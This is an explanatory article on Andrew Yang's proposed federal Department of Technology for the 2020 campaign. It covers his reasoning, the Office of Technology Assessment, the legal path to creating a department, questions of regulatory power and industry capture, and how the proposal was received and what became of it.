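# Andrew Yang's Proposed Department of Technology

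## Why Yang proposed a Department of Technology

Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, promised to create a federal Department of Technology if elected. A Cabinet-level Secretary of Technology would have led it from Silicon Valley, and it would have focused first on artificial intelligence (AI). Yang described the proposal in a few paragraphs on his campaign website, but it never became a bill.

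Yang trained as a lawyer, ran the test-preparation company Manhattan Prep, and then founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that places recent graduates in start-ups. He had never held political office when he filed to run for president in November 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Meet Andrew Yang, Democratic Presidential Candidate* classed him as a single-issue candidate focused on the future of work. Yang argued that automation had eliminated four million manufacturing jobs, mostly in the swing states that made Donald Trump president, and that truck drivers, shop workers and call center staff would lose their jobs next. He proposed the "Freedom Dividend", a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for American adults, funded by a value-added tax. He withdrew on February 11, 2020, the night of the New Hampshire primary.

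### Departments, commissions, guidance and rules

Yang proposed an executive department, one of the main divisions of the executive branch, like the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Only an act of Congress can create one, so Yang could not have set up his by signing an order. The head of a department answers to the president, who can dismiss them. The Cabinet consists of the president's senior advisers, including the vice president, the department heads, and any other officials the president gives the same rank, so a "Cabinet-level" official does not necessarily run a department. An independent commission, such as the Federal Communications Commission, has several members who serve fixed terms and decide by vote. Congress devised that form to make regulators more independent of the president.

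Agencies also differ in what they can make companies do. Guidance is official advice, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Binding rules have the force of law, but an agency can issue them only under powers that Congress has given it. A department can therefore have a secretary and a large staff but no power to write rules for an industry.

### When the idea first appeared

Yang seems to have proposed a secretary of technology before he proposed a Department of Technology. In February 2018 the *New York Times* published a profile of Yang with his first interview about the campaign. In the text that WRAL TechWire reprinted, he wants a Cabinet-level secretary of technology, based in Silicon Valley, to study how new technologies affect society. The profile doesn't mention a Department of Technology. The only new department in it is the Department of the Attention Economy, a separate body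 for regulating social media companies, which Yang described in his campaign book, *The War on Normal People*.

Verdict, a British technology news site, also reported the proposed secretary. Its profile is now undated, but it was published after the *Times* interview, which it quotes, and before Yang's book came out on April 3, 2018. It is weak as independent evidence because its account of the secretary closely follows the *Times*. It adds only that the official would study new technology "before it reaches consumers", which may be Verdict's own interpretation.

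In MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018), an interview dated December 7, the reporter asked Yang whether AI needed regulation. He replied "definitely yes" and promised "a new department of technology and a new secretary of technology". Within about ten months, the idea as reported had grown from an official who studies technology into a department that Yang proposed when asked about regulating AI. He may have published the larger version before December, since the campaign's policy page, the fullest statement of the proposal, is undated.

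### The argument

Yang 2020's *Department of Technology* argues that technology is developing faster than government can analyze its effects or enforce regulations. Yang also argues that developers can't be trusted to foresee those effects, because they "often have no idea what impact they have on humanity" and do not fully understand how their own products work. His example is machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from data or trial and error instead of following hand-written instructions. Computers were learning tasks this way much faster than people had thought possible a year earlier.

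Yang argues that legislators cannot fill the gap because they lack technical fluency and oversee a regulatory system suited to simpler technology. This argument alone supports little more than better advice for Congress. His case for permanent monitoring depends on the further claim that some mistakes cannot be undone. Yang writes that innovation should continue, but that somebody has to watch it "to make sure we don't move past a point of no return".

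He does not say what that point would look like, or how a monitor would recognize it in time. He also wants government to recruit leading technologists and consult innovators, even though he writes that "even techies don't know what's going to happen". If the people building a technology cannot foresee its effects, hiring them would give government their skill but not the ability to predict those effects. Yang's best defense is probably that government needs early notice more than forecasts, and people close to the work can at least provide that notice.

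Yang's language about legislators was fairly mild. The Forward Party, which he founded after the campaign, was blunter. Its *Department of Technology* says that technology companies want guidance and know that legislators "aren't competent enough to provide it". That sentence does not appear in the 2020 policy page.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The 2020 page opens with three very different dangers: automation is displacing workers, smartphones are causing "unknown psychological issues for our children", and technology could "destroy humanity" if experts such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are right.

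Yang had most to say about jobs. Worth's *Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang* transcribes a conversation at the May 2019 Techonomy conference in which he said he had asked 70 chief executives how many were considering having AI replace thousands of back-office workers, and all of them raised their hands. He did not blame them, since a manager who turned down such a saving could "literally be fired for not using AI". Forecasts of job losses were less settled. The *Times* profile cited a McKinsey estimate that as many as a third of American jobs might disappear by 2030, but added that other studies expected new jobs to replace most of those lost.

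Yang spoke as a parent about technology's effect on children, calling himself "deeply concerned about technology and how it affects our kids" in *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy* (2019), a November press release from his campaign. He made his fullest remark about extinction to MIT Technology Review, calling AI "a possible existential threat" and saying that any government therefore had a responsibility to put some safeguard in place.

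Yang had separate remedies for two of these dangers, the Freedom Dividend for lost jobs and the Department of the Attention Economy for phones and social media. So the Department of Technology was his main answer to the remaining danger, catastrophe. Yang never made this division himself, and the policy page opens with jobs and phones, presumably because voters already worried about them.

### "24 years behind"

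Yang often cited the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment as evidence that government had fallen behind. In May 2019 he told VentureBeat (2019), a technology news site, that the US government was "clearly 24 years behind", because "they literally got rid of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995". Since then, he said, the country had been "flying blind". The figure is the number of years since the office closed, not a measurement of federal expertise. He made the same complaint about national security. OnTheIssues' *Andrew Yang Technology* records his answer to a question about Russian election hacking, in which he listed AI among the threats of the century and said "we are decades behind the curve on technology".

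The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an advisory office of Congress with no regulatory power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces it to a complaint in the 1960s that members of Congress had to judge technical programs with little to go on except the testimony of the executive agencies that wanted them. Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", as Representative Chuck Mosher put it in 1972, the year Congress passed the act that created the office. Its task was to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. Typically a committee chair asked for a study, and staff and outside contractors carried it out. The report laid out the issues without recommending a particular policy. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed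 the office. In a little over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million a year.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment found it slow, since a full report could take 18 months or more and might arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, especially in its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1995, when Congress was looking for ways to shrink government, the most influential argument was that the office duplicated the work of other agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its funding, conceded that it had "done a good job" but said other congressional agencies could do the same work. An amendment to move most of its money and analysts to the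 Congressional Research Service failed. The office closed on September 29, 1995, with a full-time staff of 143 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for that purpose, but the final spending law left it out.

Congress still had some help assessing technology, so "flying blind" is too strong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019. That year it opened a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. But Yang was right that Congress had given up most of its earlier capacity. Sixteen assessments in 17 years is few compared with the OTA's 750 publications, even though many of those were short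 papers.

This may not support creating a Department of Technology. The OTA served Congress, so its closure left the legislature with less expertise. A new department would have added expertise to the executive branch, which Mosher thought already had too much. Yang also promised to revive the OTA, which partly answers this objection.

### Federal AI policy in 2019

When Yang spoke to VentureBeat, the main statement of federal AI policy was an executive order that President Trump had signed three months earlier, on February 11, 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), created the American AI Initiative, which assigned tasks to existing agencies and set up no new one. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a budget priority, and those with useful data had to look for ways to share more of it with researchers.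 The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI.

On regulation, the order gave the White House budget office 180 days to write a memorandum to the heads of all agencies. The memorandum was to inform their approach to AI and consider ways to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies" while protecting civil liberties and privacy. It was guidance in the sense defined above, addressed to agencies, so it put no duty on any company. Everything in the order was subject to the money Congress appropriated. A day after the signing, the American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) called the order an important first step that left the levels of research spending and education funding unsettled.

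Yang similarly told VentureBeat that the initiative was "very welcome" and "better than nothing", but that it "amounted more to an assignment of agencies" than to a commitment of resources. He said that very few of the top people in AI worked for the government, and that most of the agencies were probably doing very little.

Later evidence tends to support Yang's view. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), examined what agencies had done under this order and two other federal AI measures. The researchers could publicly verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements, and they found that 88% of the agencies they examined had failed to provide plans identifying their powers to regulate AI. Agencies may have met other requirements without public evidence of it, and the 40% figure covers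 all three measures together. Even so, the researchers inferred a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap", which is close to what Yang had said in 2019. A new department could fill such a gap, but so could giving existing agencies money and specialists, and Yang did not explain why he preferred a department.

### China

Yang's complaint about resources was partly that the United States was losing to China. He told both MIT Technology Review and VentureBeat that the Chinese government was in effect writing blank checks to its AI companies, and he added to VentureBeat that lax privacy rules gave them more data to train on. American firms, though ingenious, could not match a state's resources, and Yang had told them he would help as president.

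VentureBeat reported that Yang wanted the government to "step up and help", perhaps with capital, and to get in return "a bead on what's happening at the frontier of development in AI". In exchange for the subsidy, companies would let the government see what they were building and whether anything destructive might result.

Yang said the aim was to avoid an arms race, and that a country near the front has a better chance of doing so than one that has fallen far behind. This has some merit, since a country that is far behind has little to offer in a negotiation. But China's government could reason the same way, and two governments that each pay their industry to keep up with the other are already in a race of sorts. The plan also fits poorly with the first step of Yang's argument, that technology is advancing faster than the government can analyze it. If that is true, public money that speeds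 technology up makes the problem worse, unless the access the government gets in return is worth more than the time it loses.

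## How the department was meant to work

On his campaign's policy page, Yang promised to create the department, led by a new Secretary of Technology, and to set up a partnership between leading technology firms and government experts. The department would monitor technological developments, assess risks and create new guidance. He specified almost nothing else about the design, and his later texts differ on what power the department would have.

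### An act of Congress

Yang introduced these promises with the words "As President I will", but Congress would have had to create the department and set its powers and budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's rule that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided".

Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit reorganization plans, which under most versions of the law took effect unless Congress objected. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was created this way in 1953. The power lapsed in 1984, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) recounts. The expired law remains in the US Code, but it would not have helped Yang even if Congress had renewed it, because *Limitation on powers* (2021) forbids plans "creating a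 new executive department". Bills introduced in 2025 would revive the power and drop that ban. They would also forbid any net increase in federal staff or spending, so a president could use the power only to assemble a department from existing parts of the government.

The Department of Homeland Security shows how the ordinary route works when Congress is in a hurry. *Creation of Executive Departments* (Carr, 2003) traces the bill's passage. President George W. Bush announced the idea on June 6, 2002, and sent Congress a formal proposal on June 18. The House majority leader introduced it as a bill six days later. Twelve standing committees considered it, and a special committee put together the version that the House passed on July 26 by 295 votes to 132. The Senate then spent September arguing over job protections and bargaining rights for the department's employees. It passed the bill on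 November 19, after the midterm elections, by 90 votes to 9. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Bush signed it on November 25. The Senate confirmed the first secretary, Tom Ridge, in January 2003, and the department opened on March 1, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library.

Yang would have started from a weaker position than Bush did with the Department of Homeland Security. Bush was responding to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an Obama administration official later told senators that a reorganization made in a crisis was poor evidence that Congress could manage one in normal times. Bush was also mostly rearranging existing agencies. According to Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security*, the new department absorbed 22 agencies and offices with some 200,000 employees. Yang named no agency that his department would absorb. Congress would have had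 to pay for a wholly new organization if it absorbed none, and if it absorbed some, he could have expected resistance from their staff and from the committees that oversaw them.

As president, Yang could have appointed a technology adviser with Cabinet rank without waiting for Congress to create a department. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush appointed Tom Ridge to run an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House, more than a year before Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. A technology adviser could have coordinated federal agencies, but could not have regulated companies without powers from Congress.

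### The secretary

The policy page gives the Secretary of Technology one duty, to lead the department. Yang 2020's longer technology plan of November 14, 2019 adds that the secretary would "spearhead public-private partnerships" to tackle emerging threats and maximize the benefits of innovation. Those aims conflict when a product is both profitable and risky, and Yang did not say which would come first.

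Yang also did not say what qualifications the secretary would need, or how the job would relate to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which already advised the president on technology. He wanted to increase that office's staff to about 150, roughly the number it had under President Obama.

The secretary would have answered to the president, so Yang's successor could have redirected the department to other work. This would have been a weakness because the department was supposed to watch for a "point of no return", and it would have had to keep watching after Yang left office.

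### Guidance or regulation

Yang promised only "guidance" from the department. Yet Yang 2020's policy page also calls for a department "in charge of leading technological regulation in the 21st century". Both descriptions could fit a department that drafted bills for Congress and coordinated agencies that already have regulatory powers, though Yang never said he meant this.

The campaign probably added the sentence about leading regulation later. *Andrew Yang Policy on REGULATE AI AND OTHER EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES* (Sherman A1, 2019), posted on the online forum Democratic Underground on June 5, 2019, seems to be a copy of an earlier version of the page. In that copy, the paragraph ends just before the sentence, but the three promises are the same. Regulation was already in the title, so the campaign seems to have strengthened its argument for a regulator without giving the department more power.

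The November plan doesn't make clear whether the department would regulate. Yang discussed it in a section on antitrust and regulation, but the only work he described for it was monitoring, analysis and partnerships. In the list of promises, the department and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) appear on the same line.

The campaign used stronger words a month later, when it answered questions that Recode, Vox's technology site, had put to every Democratic campaign in a series that included *Should we break up Big Tech?* (2019). Asked about facial recognition, Yang's campaign said the department would work with government bodies and private industry to "monitor and regulate" emerging technologies, including facial recognition and AI. This could mean that the department would write rules itself or help other agencies write them.

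Only the Forward Party has clearly proposed a regulator. Its version of the department would "take on regulatory powers over the technology sector" and make sure other departments had the technical knowledge they needed. The party's page dates from after the campaign and is evidence of what Yang's party came to want, but Yang had not promised those powers in his 2020 proposal.

Advice was the only tool Yang specified for the Department of Technology, although his campaign knew the difference between advice and rules. In the November plan, he promised that the government would provide "guidance (and regulation, if needed)" on design features that keep young people looking at screens. His promise about the department left out the words in brackets. That may be careless drafting, since the whole proposal is a few paragraphs long. Yang had told MIT Technology Review that AI needed regulation,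 and he probably expected the department to have a large part in it.

### An example: releasing an AI model

Suppose a company plans to release a powerful AI model in six weeks, and the department's staff suspect that criminals could use it to break into computer systems.

If the department could only give guidance, its staff could ask the company for its test results, but the company could refuse. They could also publish advice on how to test such a model and which safeguards to add. If the company ignored the advice and released the model, it would break no law. The secretary could then criticize the company in public, warn other agencies or ask Congress to act. That prospect might be enough to make the company follow the advice, especially if it wanted government contracts or feared a stricter law. A company in a close race with a competitor would have more reason to release the model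 anyway, so the department would probably have the least influence when the pressure to skip tests or safeguards was greatest.

Before the department could issue binding rules, Congress would have to give it power over AI models, such as the power to require safety tests. The department would then normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and publish a final version, which can easily take a year or more. Once the rule was in force, a company that released an untested model would be breaking the law, but a rule begun six weeks before a model's release would come far too late to cover it. Guidance is quicker to write and revise, which is an advantage if technology moves as fast as Yang believed.

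Even a binding rule might not stop the release. If it only required the company to test the model and report the results, the company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. To prevent that, the department would need a licensing system or the power to order a product off the market. None of the texts mentions licensing, inspections by the department, penalties it could impose, its budget or the size of its staff.

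One of Yang's stated goals was to "prevent technological threats to humanity from developing without oversight". Such oversight requires at least a right to know what companies are building. Yang relied on companies to share this information voluntarily, or to give access in return for subsidies, an exchange he had described to VentureBeat.

### Silicon Valley

Yang's texts give no reason for basing the department in Silicon Valley, but presumably he wanted it close to the companies it would watch and the people it would hire. The Pentagon had already tried something similar with its Defense Innovation Unit. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the Pentagon opened the unit in April 2015 with headquarters in Mountain View, California, because the technology it needed was increasingly coming from commercial firms. At first the unit mostly built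 connections. In 2016 it introduced a faster way to pay companies for prototypes, and by the end of the 2023 fiscal year it had made 450 such awards. By its own count, 51% of the completed prototypes went into production. The unit was still operating in October 2026, when Vincent reported a change of leader in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026).

A federal office can work with Silicon Valley technology companies, at least when it buys from them. A department that wanted companies to reveal the risks of their products would have had less to offer them, unless it also gave out the subsidies Yang had in mind.

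The unit also concluded that, despite its closeness to companies, its work up to 2023 had a limited effect, partly because the military struggles to turn successful prototypes into large orders. It has since placed staff in the military commands that use the equipment, and its director now reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. Yang's department could have had a similar problem if its experts understood AI companies well but had little influence over the rest of the government.

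The Bureau of Land Management fared worse when it left Washington. In July 2019 it announced that its headquarters would move to Grand Junction, Colorado, and that other headquarters jobs would go to offices across the West, closer to the federal land it manages. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021) reports that 176 employees had to relocate, of whom 41 agreed and 135 left their posts. The Interior Department had earlier reported 287 departures. A bureau spokesman later accepted GAO's numbers and explained, in an article carried by The Durango Herald, that the department's count included vacant positions and people already working in state offices. Vacancies at headquarters rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 the following March, and hiring restrictions made them harder to fill. Most of the 13 bureau managers GAO interviewed said that the vacancies had delayed guidance or policy.

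Those losses are weak evidence about a new department, which could hire people who already lived in California. They would be relevant if Congress built the department out of existing agencies in Washington, as it did with Homeland Security. The bureau's reason for returning to Washington applies more directly. In September 2021 the Secretary of the Interior announced that the national headquarters would move back so its leaders could coordinate with Congress and other agencies, while Grand Junction would become a western headquarters. Yang wanted his department to work with congressional leaders as well as industry, so it too would probably have needed a substantial office in Washington.

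### Partners, recruits and regulatory capture

The partnership was to bring together "leading tech firms" and government experts to identify threats and suggest ways to reduce them. Yang did not say which firms would take part, whether they would have to share confidential information, or whether the public would see the results. He also did not include smaller companies, university researchers or consumer groups.

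This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The largest companies would help decide which dangers the government took seriously. They could steer attention away from their own products, or recommend safeguards that they could afford and smaller rivals could not. Government experts would struggle to object if most of what they knew came from those same companies.

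On the other hand, if even the developers of AI do not fully understand it, as Yang argued, officials who keep their distance from them will understand it less. Companies would also have less reason to capture a department without binding powers, because it could not force their rivals to do anything. But a company that had helped to write weak guidance could still cite it as proof that its products were safe. The danger of capture would be much greater in the Forward Party's version, where the department could write rules for the whole sector.

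Yang addressed one cause of capture, regulators' hope of a well-paid job in the industry. In *Stop the D.C. Revolving Door* (Yang 2020), he wrote that companies often pay former officials five to ten times their government salary, which makes it "very natural for regulators to go easy" on those companies. He proposed to raise the pay of Cabinet members and the heads of regulatory agencies, and to bar them from speaking fees and lucrative board seats for at least ten years after they left office. Other regulators would also earn much more but could not become paid lobbyists, and after leaving the government they would receive a stipend for as long as they obeyed that ban. Yang did not mention the Department of Technology there, but its secretary would have been covered as a member of the Cabinet.

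These promises are narrower than the argument for them. Yang wrote that regulators should not be able to "go back to their old jobs", but for most staff he proposed to ban only lobbying. An engineer could have left the department for a highly paid job at an AI company that did not involve lobbying the government. The Forward Party would also bar former regulators only from lobbying firms, and only for a time.

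A wider ban would have made it harder to recruit the technologists Yang wanted, many of whom would expect to return to the industry. In his separate plan for the OTA, he suggested tax breaks for companies that let employees put off their jobs to spend several years in government. That is reasonable for an office that only advises Congress, but in a regulator it would mean that some staff were overseeing their future employers. Higher pay would not solve the information problem either, because a well-paid, honest official would still depend on what the companies chose to show. The more direct remedy is to require companies to disclose what the regulator needs to know.

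### The Department of the Attention Economy

Yang's November plan would have required social media platforms that carried political advertising or let users share news to make their algorithms open source or disclose them confidentially to a separate Department of the Attention Economy. The Department of Technology would have had no right to these disclosures, although many of the algorithms use machine learning and AI was supposed to be the department's first subject.

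The Department of the Attention Economy would have dealt with smartphones, social media, games and chat apps, and especially with their effects on children. Yang wanted it to issue guidelines on designing and using them, with separate ones for different ages, that addressed features such as autoplaying videos for children under 16, endless feeds and unlimited recommendations. He also suggested using AI to detect when a child was using a device, so that companies could cap the hours. *Minimize Harm of Modern Tech on Our Children* (Yang 2020) adds that the department would investigate how to regulate certain companies, as government had once regulated broadcasters and phone companies. *As president, I will establish a Department of the Attention Economy* (Yang 2019), an article for CNN, is firmer, saying the department would "implement regulations" to curb the harm done by smartphones and social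 media.

This second department would also have needed an act of Congress, and Yang did not explain why the two should be separate. An AI system inside a chat app for teenagers would have fallen under both, but neither department's description says which would have taken the lead.

### The revived OTA

The OTA would have been easier to set up than the department because it needed only money. Yang was also more willing to fight for it. He promoted it in the fifth Democratic debate (Mills 2019, *Time to Reeducate Congress About Science & Tech*). In *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Yang 2020), he promised not to sign any budget that left it out or did not give it enough staff. He made no such threat for the Department of Technology.

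Yang argued that Congress needed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it could not properly oversee the executive branch while the president had a science office and Congress had no equivalent. A Department of Technology would have widened that gap, making the OTA more necessary. The department would have monitored technology for the president and advised companies, while the OTA would have briefed Congress, including on whether the department was doing its job.

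Yang praised the OTA for being "free of industry influence". The department would not have been, because it was built around a partnership with industry. The OTA could therefore have given Congress a second opinion on the department's findings, although Yang did not assign it that role. If its reports still took 18 months or more, the OTA would have been too slow to help with the release of a single AI model, but it could have advised Congress on which powers to give the department.

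## How the proposal was received and what became of it

Few people commented on the Department of Technology during Yang's campaign. Critics of his technology policy mostly wrote about other parts of it. After 2020 the Forward Party kept a version of the proposal, but Yang seems to have stopped calling for a department, though he continued to warn about AI.

### What the critics wrote about

*Mother Jones* described the department in November 2019 and criticized Yang's faith in cooperation with the industry. The criticism was reasonable because the plan relied on voluntary disclosure.

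Another direct criticism came in 2021, when Yang was running for mayor of New York. For *Only One NYC Mayor Candidate Is Promising to Ban Facial Recognition*, VICE asked the eight leading Democrats whether they would stop the police from using the technology. Yang's campaign did not reply, so VICE cited what he had told Vox as a presidential candidate, that his new department would monitor and regulate such things, and called the answer "vague". It was vague as an answer about policing, because Yang had named the body that would deal with facial recognition without saying what police should be allowed to do with it.

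The libertarian magazine Reason published two attacks on Yang's technology plan of November 14, 2019, but neither was about the Department of Technology. Binion (2019), in *Andrew Yang Proposes Making Social Media Algorithms Subject to Federal Approval*, objected to Yang's wish to amend Section 230, the law that shields websites from some kinds of liability for what their users post. Binion argued that Yang had misread the law and that weakening it would lead platforms to delete far too much or stop moderating altogether. Yang also wanted companies to work with the government on algorithms that limit disinformation. Binion asked who in government would decide what counted as disinformation, and what would stop a later administration from suppressing speech it disliked. Binion did not raise this worry about the Department of Technology, though it applies there too, more mildly.

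Four days later, Gillespie (2019) criticized Yang's other proposed department in *Andrew Yang's 'Department of the Attention Economy'*. He doubted that a new agency could do anything except "expand the size, scope, and spending of government" and limit speech, and he thought the science on social media and children was far from settled. His objection about spending applies equally to the Department of Technology, but the one about speech mostly doesn't, because that department was not meant to deal with online content.

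In its press release on the plan, Yang's campaign had pointed reporters to the second department, the Department of the Attention Economy, as a "major highlight". The American Presidency Project has archived the release.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, also left out the Department of Technology when it picked one good and one bad idea from each of ten candidates in September 2019. *The Best and Worst Tech Policy Ideas From Each Presidential Candidate* lists reviving the Office of Technology Assessment as Yang's best idea, because ITIF thought Congress needed independent advice. It lists the basic income as his worst, because ITIF expected it to feed fears of automation and draw people out of work. We can infer little about ITIF's opinion of the department from its omission, since each candidate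 had only two places. But ITIF chose ideas by how much they would help or harm innovation, so the omission suggests that it expected the department to have less effect than a basic income.

The subject also did not fit what people meant by technology policy at the time. *Big Tech in 2020*, a voters' guide from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, compared the candidates on privacy, disinformation, political advertising and whether to break up companies like Facebook and Google. These issues all concerned the internet companies of the day, and the comparison did not mention Yang's proposal for a federal department for AI.

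### Yang and his rivals

Yang talked about AI much more than the other candidates did. The technology news site The Next Web searched a year of tweets (April 2018 to April 2019) by 27 actual and potential candidates for mentions of artificial intelligence, machine learning or robots. It found 126 such tweets, 70 by Yang and 37 by John Delaney, a former Maryland congressman. Seventeen of the 27, including Joe Biden, Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris, had written none. The measure is crude, since it left out speeches and interviews and counted a joke about robots that had nothing to do with the technology, but the gap is too wide for those faults to explain.

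The same site called Yang's platform "arguably the most comprehensively detailed" of any modern presidential candidate's. That may have hurt the proposed department, which was a short item on a very long list and had to compete with the basic income for attention.

In *The great AI debate*, an opinion article in The Hill from about a year before the election, Golnar Pooya complained that few Democrats had offered "even hints" of a national AI strategy and that only Delaney had a complete one. Delaney wanted to raise research funding sharply, bring technology professionals into government, welcome skilled immigrants, and have an interagency body consider how to manage the drawbacks of AI. Pooya mentioned Yang only for his warnings about jobs and his basic income proposal.

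This omission is more telling than ITIF's, because Pooya was comparing the candidates on AI specifically and Yang's policy page had been public for months. Still, her judgment was probably right, since Delaney had proposed a strategy and Yang only an institution that might one day produce one. Pooya herself suggested regular audits of machine learning models, with outside review by companies, universities, civil rights groups and a government advisory council. That would have included several groups that Yang's partnership with "leading tech firms" left out.

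The clearest comparison comes from the Recode survey, in which Molla and Stewart asked how, if at all, the candidates would regulate facial recognition for surveillance and policing. Recode published six answers:

| Candidate | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Ban its use in policing, including immigration enforcement |
| Tom Steyer | It "has no place in policing" |
| Elizabeth Warren | A task force to set privacy protections for this and other surveillance technology |
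| Pete Buttigieg | Expert talks leading to formal guidance, then an interagency council led by the Commerce and Justice departments |
| Michael Bennet | Clear policies from all levels of government, with secure data and democratic consent |
| Andrew Yang | A Department of Technology to monitor and regulate it along with other emerging technologies |

Biometric Update, a trade publication, took the survey as a sign that Democrats wanted tighter regulation, but the candidates disagreed about how to get it. Sanders and Steyer had decided what the police should not do, while Warren, Buttigieg and Yang each described a process for deciding later. Yang's would have been the slowest to start, because Congress had to create his department first. Buttigieg's council would have drawn on existing departments and done much the same work as Yang's department, such as reviewing guidance, helping Congress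 write laws and overseeing federal standards. The advantage of Yang's proposal was its breadth, since a permanent department could have moved on to the next troubling technology without waiting for a president to convene another council.

Sanders's ban also shows what kind of promise did get noticed. When he announced it in August 2019, the digital rights group Fight for the Future pointed out that Harris, Warren and Cory Booker had voiced concern about face scanning but had not put a ban in their platforms (Common Dreams, 2019). ITIF named the ban his worst idea, arguing that it would make crimes harder to investigate, and Pooya called it extreme and perhaps counterproductive. Supporters and opponents knew what the ban would do, but Yang had not said what powers his department would have, which gave them much less to argue about.

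### Did Yang understand the danger?

Some effective altruists looked at Yang more closely. Their movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them think AI could cause human extinction. In 2019 Yang tweeted about a conversation with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on that danger, and effective altruists argued online about what the tweet proved.

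One sceptic thought the phone call proved very little, arguing that nobody learns much about extinction risk from a single call, that plenty of politicians would enjoy half an hour with a famous philosopher, and that a polite candidate would tweet enthusiastically if a donor had arranged it. Somebody replied by quoting the warning in the campaign's AI policy that the technology might "destroy humanity". The sceptic conceded that this was more distinctive, but no more so than what Hillary Clinton wrote after the 2016 election, repeating similar warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

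Other participants doubted that it mattered whether Yang understood. They thought researchers had not yet worked out any policy that a president could usefully adopt, so a president who felt obliged to do something about AI would probably do harm. They also thought Yang might tie the subject to his disputed claims about automation and make it a partisan issue. Yang's defenders answered that a president who was open to the problem would be more likely to listen once there were good proposals. One suggested that he could invite leading researchers to the White House and work toward a treaty banning research into AI with general, human-like abilities.

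If nobody knew what the government should do, an agency to monitor AI and assess its risks was a fairly sensible first step, and less likely to do damage than an early treaty or law. But the participants in this dispute seem to have used the proposal mainly as evidence of what Yang believed, and to have had little interest in whether it would work.

Yang later gave the sceptics some support. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, released an interview with him in December 2021. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Yang had thought much about AI escaping human control since the conversation with Bostrom. "Not as much as I'd like," Yang said. He was "a little bit less concerned" about such scenarios than about AI making inequality worse, but he agreed that even a minuscule chance of extinction would justify spending trillions of dollars to prevent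 it. He had called AI a possible existential threat three years earlier and still took that risk seriously in principle, but it was evidently not his main concern.

### A job with Biden

After withdrawing, Yang supported Biden and hoped to work for him. Shortly after the Democratic convention in August 2020, he told the journalist Ezra Klein in *Andrew Yang on 2020, UBI, and fixing government* that he had held "very general, informal conversations" with Biden's team about "some sort of technology-facing role". The role would have involved some of the concerns he had campaigned on. He singled out the effect of social media on children's mental health, which his platform had assigned to the Department of the Attention Economy.

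Klein asked Yang where he would start in modernizing the government's approach to technology. Yang said he would expand the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that the government set up after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, and did not mention a new department. The team had about 180 people, and Yang thought it should have 10 to 20 times as many and more power to get things done. He also wanted experts to study individual social media companies from the inside, since each has its own features and general antitrust rules would not fit them all.

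He then suggested "some kind of West Coast base of operation", because many technologists might not want to uproot their families. This is the best available explanation of why he had wanted the department in Silicon Valley, though it is a reason to have an office there, not to put the headquarters there.

These ideas would have covered much of the department's recruiting and some of its monitoring, and a president could have started them through existing agencies. They would have done little about the dangers of advanced AI. The US Digital Service helps the government use technology well, but judging whether a company's new model is safe takes a different skill.

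Nothing came of the talks, and in 2021 Yang ran for mayor of New York and lost. On his campaign website, he praised a city law that made the police disclose basic information about their surveillance tools, and promised policies based on the law's yearly audits. This was more specific than his answer to Recode, probably because the city already had a law to build on.

### "Who's providing these guardrails?"

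By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Yang had much less faith in government. He expected firms to compete to build better AI, and he wondered "who the hell's providing" the guardrails people talked about. He said the government "doesn't understand the stuff at all" and mostly did not care, because politicians got no press coverage for it. He had more confidence in some AI organizations, where he knew people.

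Yang had cited official ignorance in 2019 as a reason to build a department, but he later blamed it on bad incentives, which a department would not fix. In his view, members of Congress answered to small groups of partisan primary voters and thought no further ahead than the next election, so he put his effort into open primaries and ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. This was partly reasonable, since a Congress with no interest in AI was unlikely to have created the department or funded it well. But voting reform takes many years, and Yang himself believed that AI was moving fast.

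He still saw some role for policy. He told Wiblin he favored a tax on AI, and he supported the "Windfall Clause", a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away profits above some very high level. He said that Humanity Forward, the lobbying group he had founded, should work on AI's effects on society. He also liked Wiblin's idea of an office that would forecast how today's policies will affect people 50 to 150 years from now. That office would have resembled the OTA more than the Department of Technology.

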